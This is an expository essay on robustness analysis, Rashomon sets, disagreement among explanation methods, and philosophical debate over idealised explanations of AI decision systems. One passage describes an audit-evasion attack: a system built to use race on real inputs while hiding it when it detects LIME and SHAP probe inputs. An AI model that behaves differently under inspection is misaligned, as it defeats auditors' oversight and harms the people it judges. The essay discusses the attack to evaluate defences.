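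In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* (2026), Lehtinen responds to a 2025 argument by McLoone, Orzack and Sober. By his account, they argued that a derivation is a logical truth, so learning that it works cannot make any claim about the world more probable. Lehtinen replies that this would be right for a reasoner who already knew every consequence of her assumptions. Real modellers don't, so they learn something when a derivation succeeds without an assumption they had thought necessary. He proposes that deriving a result from a new combination of assumptions should raise confidence in the role of those assumptions, while deriving it without an assumption should lower confidence in that assumption's role. A modeller who already expected the assumption to be irrelevant learns almost nothing when the derivation succeeds without it.

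Lehtinen grants that this is not yet empirical support, which has to come from evidence for the assumptions that remain. His second rule is useful to the outsider all the same. She can reach an R² of 0.81 without car value and also without home value, so neither is necessary for that level of fidelity. This should make her suspect that a third feature lies behind both. (Rice's doubts about separating the accurate and inaccurate parts of a model apply here too, because all these replies need a core that can be separated from the rest.)

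### Different analysts, same data

In most research, one team chooses the features, and readers never see what another choice would have produced. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave the same data to 61 analysts in 29 teams and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. If light-skinned players received a red card in 4 of every 1,000 matches, dark-skinned players would receive one in about 3.6 by the lowest estimate, 5.2 by the median and 11.6 by the highest.

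Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates, the features that an analyst holds constant when making the comparison. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior expectations readily explained the variation in results.

Some of these choices change the question as well as the method. An analyst who holds a player's position constant asks whether referees treat, say, defenders from the different groups differently, while leaving position out measures the whole difference between the groups, including any part that arises because they tend to play in different positions. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the data and attributed the spread in results mainly to an unclear research question. Once they had defined precisely what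 they were estimating, the results varied only within a narrow range.

A larger project found disagreement even about the direction of an effect. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (2022), Breznau and colleagues asked 73 teams to use the same international surveys to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams submitted more than 1,200 estimates. About a quarter were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest could not be distinguished from zero. Teams differed over which countries and years to include, whether to measure the number of immigrants or the change in it, and which other features to hold constant. Breznau and colleagues recorded these decisions in detail, but the decisions explained only a small part of the variation in the estimates.

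Treating such results as votes would be a mistake. Twenty of 29 teams is 69%, but that is not the probability that referees are biased. All 29 teams also used the same ratings of players' skin tone, so an error in those ratings would have affected every estimate.

Few researchers can recruit dozens of teams. For everyone else, Silberzahn and colleagues recommend a multiverse analysis or a specification curve, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*. In both, one analyst runs every defensible analysis and reports all the results. Ten optional covariates alone give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. An analyst can make almost any conclusion look robust or fragile by adding analyses that aren't defensible.

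A longer list of features does not necessarily make a model more realistic. Levins gives the example of a model in which plants need "nutrients". Replacing that single feature with zinc and magnesium adds detail, but wrongly implies that nitrogen and phosphorus don't matter.

### Models that fit almost equally well

An analyst can also vary the weights and keep the features the same. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the name of the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, for the situation where many different models fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model g, within some chosen class, whose average error L(g) is close to the best available:

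L(g) ≤ L(best) + ε

The analyst chooses the tolerance ε. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use the Rashomon set to measure how much a feature matters. For each model, they shuffle the feature's values between cases and divide the error after shuffling by the error before. This ratio, called model reliance, is 1 if the model does not use the feature. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest ratio among the models in the set.

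In the bank example, the linear models that use car and home value and have an R² of at least 0.81 differ widely in how much they rely on car value. The best of them has a reliance of 5.7, because shuffling car value multiplies its average squared error by 5.7, from 0.94 to 5.39. Across the whole set, the reliance runs from 1 to about 10, and the weight on car value runs from 0 to 2.98. An analyst who reported only the best model would wrongly suggest that the data determine how much car value matters.

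A stricter tolerance narrows the range of possible weights but does not make the conclusion true. If the outsider accepts only models with an R² of at least 0.88, the weight on car value lies between 0.86 and 2.12. Every acceptable model then uses car value, even though the bank ignores it. If she adds income to her list of features and keeps the same tolerance, the weight on car value can be anything from −2.38 to 2.38, so even its sign is uncertain.

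Fisher and colleagues applied their method to criminal records from Broward County to study how much models that predict reoffending rely on race and sex. They also suggest using it to learn about models whose formulas are secret. That works only if the secret model belongs to the class being searched. A class of models built from public records would leave out the answers about work, education and drug use that COMPAS uses.

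Researchers who study the internals of neural networks face the same problem. Autoencoders trained from different seeds can learn different features, and Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that many circuits can pass the same test.

### When explanation methods disagree

Different explanation methods can choose different features for the same network and input. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about these disagreements, then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on tabular data, text and images.

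They measured disagreement in several ways. Suppose one method lists an applicant's three most important features as income (raises the score), debt (lowers it) and age (raises it), while another lists debt (lowers it), income (raises it) and rent (lowers it). Both lists include income and debt, so agreement is two thirds if we count shared features, even if we require their directions of effect to match. It is zero if we require their ranks to match, because income and debt swap places.

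Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods often disagreed and that practitioners had no principled way to resolve the disagreements. Many relied on rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method. Choosing a method by its faithfulness score may not resolve the disagreement, since different faithfulness scores can favour different methods.

Some disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. For the same applicant, the two versions of SHAP gave the car feature values of 0 and 1.35, and both calculations were correct. Their average, 0.675, measures neither the effect of changing the form nor the information that a car provides about income. An analyst who knows which of these she wants to measure can discard the other value.

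Other disagreements are about the network itself, and more evidence can help resolve them. When two kinds of transcoder gave different accounts of how a model completes the MIT licence, the researchers made progress by intervening on the original model. They could not have chosen between the accounts by counting how many transcoders supported each one.

### Reporting a conclusion that depends on a choice

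When a conclusion holds for only some choices of features, the modeller should say which choice it depends on. "The herd-immunity threshold is between 46% and 60%" is less informative than "The threshold is 46% if people keep their contact rates, but an epidemic that has stopped there can start growing again if those rates change." A reader of the second version knows that the next thing to measure is how long people keep the same contact rates.

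The biologist studying the poisoned lake should also say which part of her conclusion stays the same across the fits. She can report the direction of each change as robust, but she should give the fall in pike as a range, because an average of the three figures would suggest more precision than she has.

The modeller should also consider which kind of assumption made a result fail. Kuorikoski and colleagues distinguish assumptions that leave out a real factor from assumptions made only to keep the mathematics manageable. If a result disappears when the modeller restores a real factor, she has a new hypothesis about the target and can look for that factor there. If it disappears when she replaces one convenient curve with another that is no less plausible, she should treat the result as a product of the mathematics until she has evidence for one of the curves.

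An analyst's report should list the alternative sets of features she tried, including those whose results contradicted her conclusion, and any plausible feature she could not include. The outsider at the bank, for example, would write: "Car value had a positive weight in both models that included it. We had no data on income, which is correlated with car value and could account for all of this weight."

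## Judging whether a distorted explanation is acceptable

The outsider can warn readers that her model may attribute the effect of income to the car, but she cannot remove the error. Many explanations of AI systems are partly false in this way, and researchers disagree about whether a bank, court or hospital should use them at all.

### Rudin's case for replacing the black box

A black box is a system whose workings are secret or too complicated for anyone to follow. In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers who reanalysed COMPAS, urged people who make high-stakes decisions to stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. A person can follow an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, from input to output.

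If a simple explanation agreed with a bank's black-box system on every input, the bank could replace the system with the explanation. So if the bank still needs the system, the explanation must be wrong about some inputs. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, quotes Rudin's blunter version, that the explanations "must be wrong".

Suppose an explanation correctly predicts the system's decision on 90% of 10,000 loan applications. The bank can find the 1,000 wrong predictions by comparing the two outputs. But it can't use that comparison to find cases where the explanation predicts the right decision for the wrong reason, as the outsider's model did when it reached an R² of 0.81 with a feature the bank ignored. An interpretable model avoids both problems because the rules an applicant sees are the rules that produced the decision.

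The argument works best against explanations of a whole system. An explanation of one decision can be completely right about that decision but no help in making others, so the bank could not use it in place of its system. A surrogate can also match a system exactly but be too long for anyone to read.

### Whether interpretable models are accurate enough

Following Rudin's advice has little downside if interpretable models make equally good decisions. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, reports Rudin's claim that they do for many uses, where decision trees and linear regression are about as accurate as neural networks.

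Other researchers' results support her. Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* describes a 2017 study by Jung and colleagues of 165,000 pretrial release decisions. A checklist with two features, age and previous failures to appear in court, did as well as random forests that used 64. The same method was competitive with black boxes in 22 other areas. In 2015 Letham and colleagues predicted strokes with a short list of if-then rules that was nearly as accurate as a random forest.

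Páez treats these rules as examples of surrogates, but by his description both teams fitted them directly to data about defendants or patients. The rules, like the two-feature model that matched COMPAS's accuracy, are therefore better evidence that simple models can replace black boxes than that they can explain them.

The evidence is weaker for other tasks. Fleisher replies that many developers see a large advantage for neural networks in recognising images, translating and playing games. The successful checklists also rely on features that mean something to people, such as age. A single pixel means very little, so a short rule about pixels would probably be neither accurate nor informative. Even with meaningful features, a simpler model can perform worse than the original, as did the decision tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a random forest that predicts diabetes.

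A small loss of accuracy may still be worth accepting. If a black box judges 81% of 10,000 applicants correctly and an interpretable model judges 80% correctly, switching to the interpretable model adds 100 mistakes. But applicants who can read the rules may notice wrong entries on their forms and get some mistakes corrected, which Glenn Rodríguez could not do with COMPAS.

### Fleisher's defence of idealised explanations

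Fleisher answers what he calls the rationalisation objection. Critics point out that a method such as LIME explains a neural network with a linear model, which works differently from the network and sometimes disagrees with it. They conclude that the method makes people feel they understand the network when they don't. Babic and colleagues called this "fool's gold" in 2021. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) mentions a study supporting the objection, in which explanation methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained networks.

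Fleisher accepts both facts about LIME but rejects the conclusion, because successful scientific models have the same two properties. One of his examples concerns vampire bats, which feed blood to other bats that have failed to find any. Biologists use a repeated game to explain how this habit could evolve. In the game, each bat does better in the long run by returning favours. The model falsely assumes that bats reproduce asexually and that their population is infinite. These assumptions remove the effects of genetic mixing and chance, so biologists can see what returning favours contributes.

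He argues that LIME's distortions bring three benefits that idealisations bring in science:

- They simplify. A person could work through LIME's linear equation with pen and paper.
- They flag what doesn't matter. LIME gives unimportant features a weight of zero or greys them out, much as the ideal gas law sets the forces between molecules to zero.
- They focus attention on one pattern. LIME considers only small changes to an input, which are often the changes an applicant could make.

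In one case, LIME showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. LIME's linear model worked nothing like the classifier, but the engineers learned something true and useful about the classifier from it.

Fleisher grants that any crude falsehood can make a model simpler, so these benefits count only if the model also predicts well. He also grants that successful uses of these methods may be rare at present. He claims only that nobody has shown the methods to be hopeless in principle, and the wolf example is enough to support that.

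The comparison with science is less convincing when the explanation is for a member of the public. Flagging works because a competent user sees at once that the zero is false. A physicist knows that molecules attract one another, but a loan applicant who sees a zero beside "time in job" will probably believe it. Physicists also can't choose which gas they study, whereas a bank can replace its system with a simpler one. Fleisher accepts that a bank has strong reason to switch when the simpler system is about as accurate.

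### Páez on models of models

Páez calls very simple surrogates "toy surrogate models", after the toy models of science, such as Volterra's equations. A toy model of a lake is about the lake, just as a detailed model is, but a toy surrogate is about another model. Páez thinks this difference changes what could justify the surrogate's distortions.

A toy surrogate is not a Galilean idealisation, because fully correcting it would just give back the black box that people could not understand in the first place. He also argues that the surrogate's designer cannot claim to have distorted only features that make no difference, because the Rashomon set usually contains many surrogates that rely on different features, and accuracy alone is not enough to choose between them.

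Páez therefore judges a surrogate by what it enables people to do. It must approximate the black box reasonably well, and studies must show that real users understand it. In the diabetes case, a doctor might use the tree to predict which patients the forest will rate as high risk, and a patient might use it to see how smoking affects her rating. Few researchers run such user studies. In a survey Páez cites, only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included users.

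Páez's standard rightly makes success depend on who is using the surrogate and why. But he gives up too quickly on finding out which features matter. When two surrogates are equally accurate, someone with access to the black box can change a disputed feature and see whether the output changes. His standard could also approve a surrogate that helps people for the wrong reasons. A patient who changes her habits to improve her rating may not improve her health, and Páez concedes that a surrogate does not provide the causal knowledge she would need.

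### What it means for a feature to make a difference

Fleisher describes explanations of AI systems as information about causes. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, argues that this is, strictly speaking, a mistake. A computer chip has causes and effects, but people who ask why a system gave an output usually want to know about the mathematical function the chip calculates. Numbers do not cause one another, and the same function could run on a different chip.

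Buijsman still keeps most of the familiar account of explanation. The output depends on the input, meaning a different input could have given a different output. He adds that this dependence runs from input to output, because any computer running the system has to process the input before it produces the output.

If he is right, defenders of idealised explanations lose little by no longer talking about causes, because they can still test which features make a difference by changing an entry and recalculating the score.

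### Sullivan's framework

Sullivan begins with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the national health institute treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. The institute later removed this distortion because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms. The ideal gas law is also false but is still in use, so falsehood alone can't explain why the Dutch distortion failed. In the Dutch case, the distorted feature affected what people wanted to know.

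Sullivan's SIDEs framework is meant to distinguish idealisations from deceptive explanations. A researcher evaluates an explanation in four stages, and the explanation has to pass each one and stay consistent with its purpose throughout.

A researcher judging a distorted explanation starts with its purpose. An explanation might help an engineer find faults, help an applicant challenge a decision, or show the applicant how to get a different one. These purposes can conflict. If a system refused someone mainly because of her race, advice about what to change would have to leave out the main reason, which she would need to challenge the decision.

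Next the researcher identifies the kind of idealisation and its justification. Sullivan assumes for the sake of argument that explanation methods aim at the minimalist kind, which distorts only features that make no difference. She then asks for a rule that could show whether a method has succeeded, and considers three:

- Under the "map" rule, the explanation must give the same output as the black box for every input, or e(x) = b(x) for all x.
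- Under the "elimination" rule, removing any of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant must leave the black box's decision unchanged.
- Under the "probability" rule, one of the other rules must hold with a probability above some threshold.

The last stage concerns what users are told. Physicists know when the gas law becomes inaccurate, but most people who receive explanations of AI systems lack comparable knowledge of those systems. A researcher therefore has to test whether users understand the explanation's purpose and limits.

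### Why common methods fail

LIME and SHAP, which measure the importance of features, fail the map rule. Sullivan cites a 2019 comparison in which the best method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Failing the rule is not by itself a fair reason to reject them, because the ideal gas law would also fail it for dense gases.

Elimination is a better rule for explaining a single decision, but Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested it directly. She had indirect evidence that LIME and SHAP do not reliably satisfy it. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest developer can hide the most important feature from both methods. The developer builds a system that bases its decisions about real people on a feature such as race, but ignores that feature when it detects the artificial inputs these methods generate.

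Counterfactual methods look for a small change to the input that would reverse the decision. Their supporters say these explanations cannot be false, because they come from the black box itself. Sullivan replies that the method still selects a few changes from a vast number and presents them as the relevant ones. Buijsman notes that this choice depends on how the method measures distance between inputs, and that realistic measures are very hard to design.

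Counterfactual methods face a further problem when people use them for advice. A method only has to describe the black box to explain a decision, but to advise an applicant it must also account for how her circumstances affect one another in real life. According to a review that Sullivan cites, most work on such advice makes no attempt to model these effects.

The bank's own system adds further distortion. Sullivan argues in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that machine-learning models are themselves highly idealised. For example, some treat inputs as independent when they are not. A method that explains such a model then idealises it again.

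### One refused loan

The same distortion can be acceptable for one purpose and harmful for another. In an invented example, a lender's system scores applicants by multiplying their income by 2 and subtracting 3 times their debt, both in tens of thousands of pounds. It subtracts another 4 if the applicant has been in her job for less than a year, and it approves applicants who score 5 or more. The lender explains its decisions with a shorter formula that leaves out time in the job.

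An applicant earns £40,000, owes £20,000 and has been in her job for three years. The lender refuses her and writes that her debt is too high for her income. The table shows her position now and after two possible changes.

| | Short formula | Actual score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 | 2 | Refused |
| She pays off £10,000 | 5 | 5 | Approved |
| She moves to a new job that pays £55,000 | 5 | 1 | Refused |

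If the letter is meant to explain the refusal, leaving out time in the job does no harm. The lender can check this with the elimination rule, by keeping her income and debt the same and trying every possible length of time in the job. The score is always 2 or −2, so the system refuses her every time.

The formula still fails the map rule. Even if it gives the right decision for 90% of applicants, the other 10% have all been in their jobs for less than a year, so the lender needs a different letter for them.

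Suppose the lender also wants to advise her. If it uses a counterfactual method that measures changes in pounds, it will advise her to pay off £10,000, because that is a smaller change than earning £15,000 more. If the method measures percentages, the lender will advise her to raise her income, because that is a rise of 37.5%, while her debt would have to fall by 50%. This advice is correct about the system, provided nothing else on her form changes. But if she raises her income by changing jobs, two entries change at once and the lender will refuse her again.

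At the last stage, the lender should ask a group of applicants what they would do after reading the letter. If many would look for a better-paid job, the letter needs a sentence such as "We also consider time in your job, and changing jobs may lower your score." A general warning that the explanation is simplified would not help, because applicants still wouldn't know which step to avoid.

Rudin would ask why the lender uses the short formula at all. The system's full rule is only one sentence longer, so the lender could print it in the letter. The short formula would be easier to defend if the system combined hundreds of features in ways too complex to describe in a letter.

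### Where the parties disagree

Much of the disagreement is about how much the recipient of an explanation knows. Fleisher's best examples involve scientists and engineers, who can treat an explanation as a clue and test it. Rudin is concerned with decisions about people who often have to take an explanation on trust. Both can be right about their own cases. An engineer could reasonably use LIME to look for faults in a system, even though a court should not use the same output to defend that system.

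Nobody in this dispute defends an explanation that hides the feature that determined a decision. Fleisher himself writes that if a lender cites low income to justify a refusal, income must have been the reason for it. The parties disagree about whether anyone can be sure of this when the system is a black box. For each application, a lender can test the features its explanation left out. The applicant can't, and the lender has a motive to choose whichever explanation sounds best. An outside examiner with access to the system would make such explanations easier to trust.

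Sullivan suggests using several explanation methods together, partly because an attack designed to fool one may not fool another. In Slack's experiments, attacks aimed at LIME did not work on SHAP, although attacks aimed at SHAP did affect LIME. But someone has to decide how to combine conflicting explanations, and too many explanations can confuse people. Sullivan therefore thinks this approach may work better for engineers checking a system than for the public.

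Whether a distorted explanation is acceptable also depends on whether an interpretable alternative exists. For loans and bail, the evidence for interpretable models is good enough that an organisation should have to try one on its own data before it claims to need a partly false explanation. For translation or image recognition, there is often no comparable alternative, so the options are a distorted explanation, no explanation, or not using the system.

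Sullivan notes that some philosophers would do without an explanation if the system had proved reliable in tests. This is a reasonable position for a patient who mainly wants an accurate diagnosis. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to challenge a decision, because she cannot learn from a system's error rate whether it made a mistake in her case.
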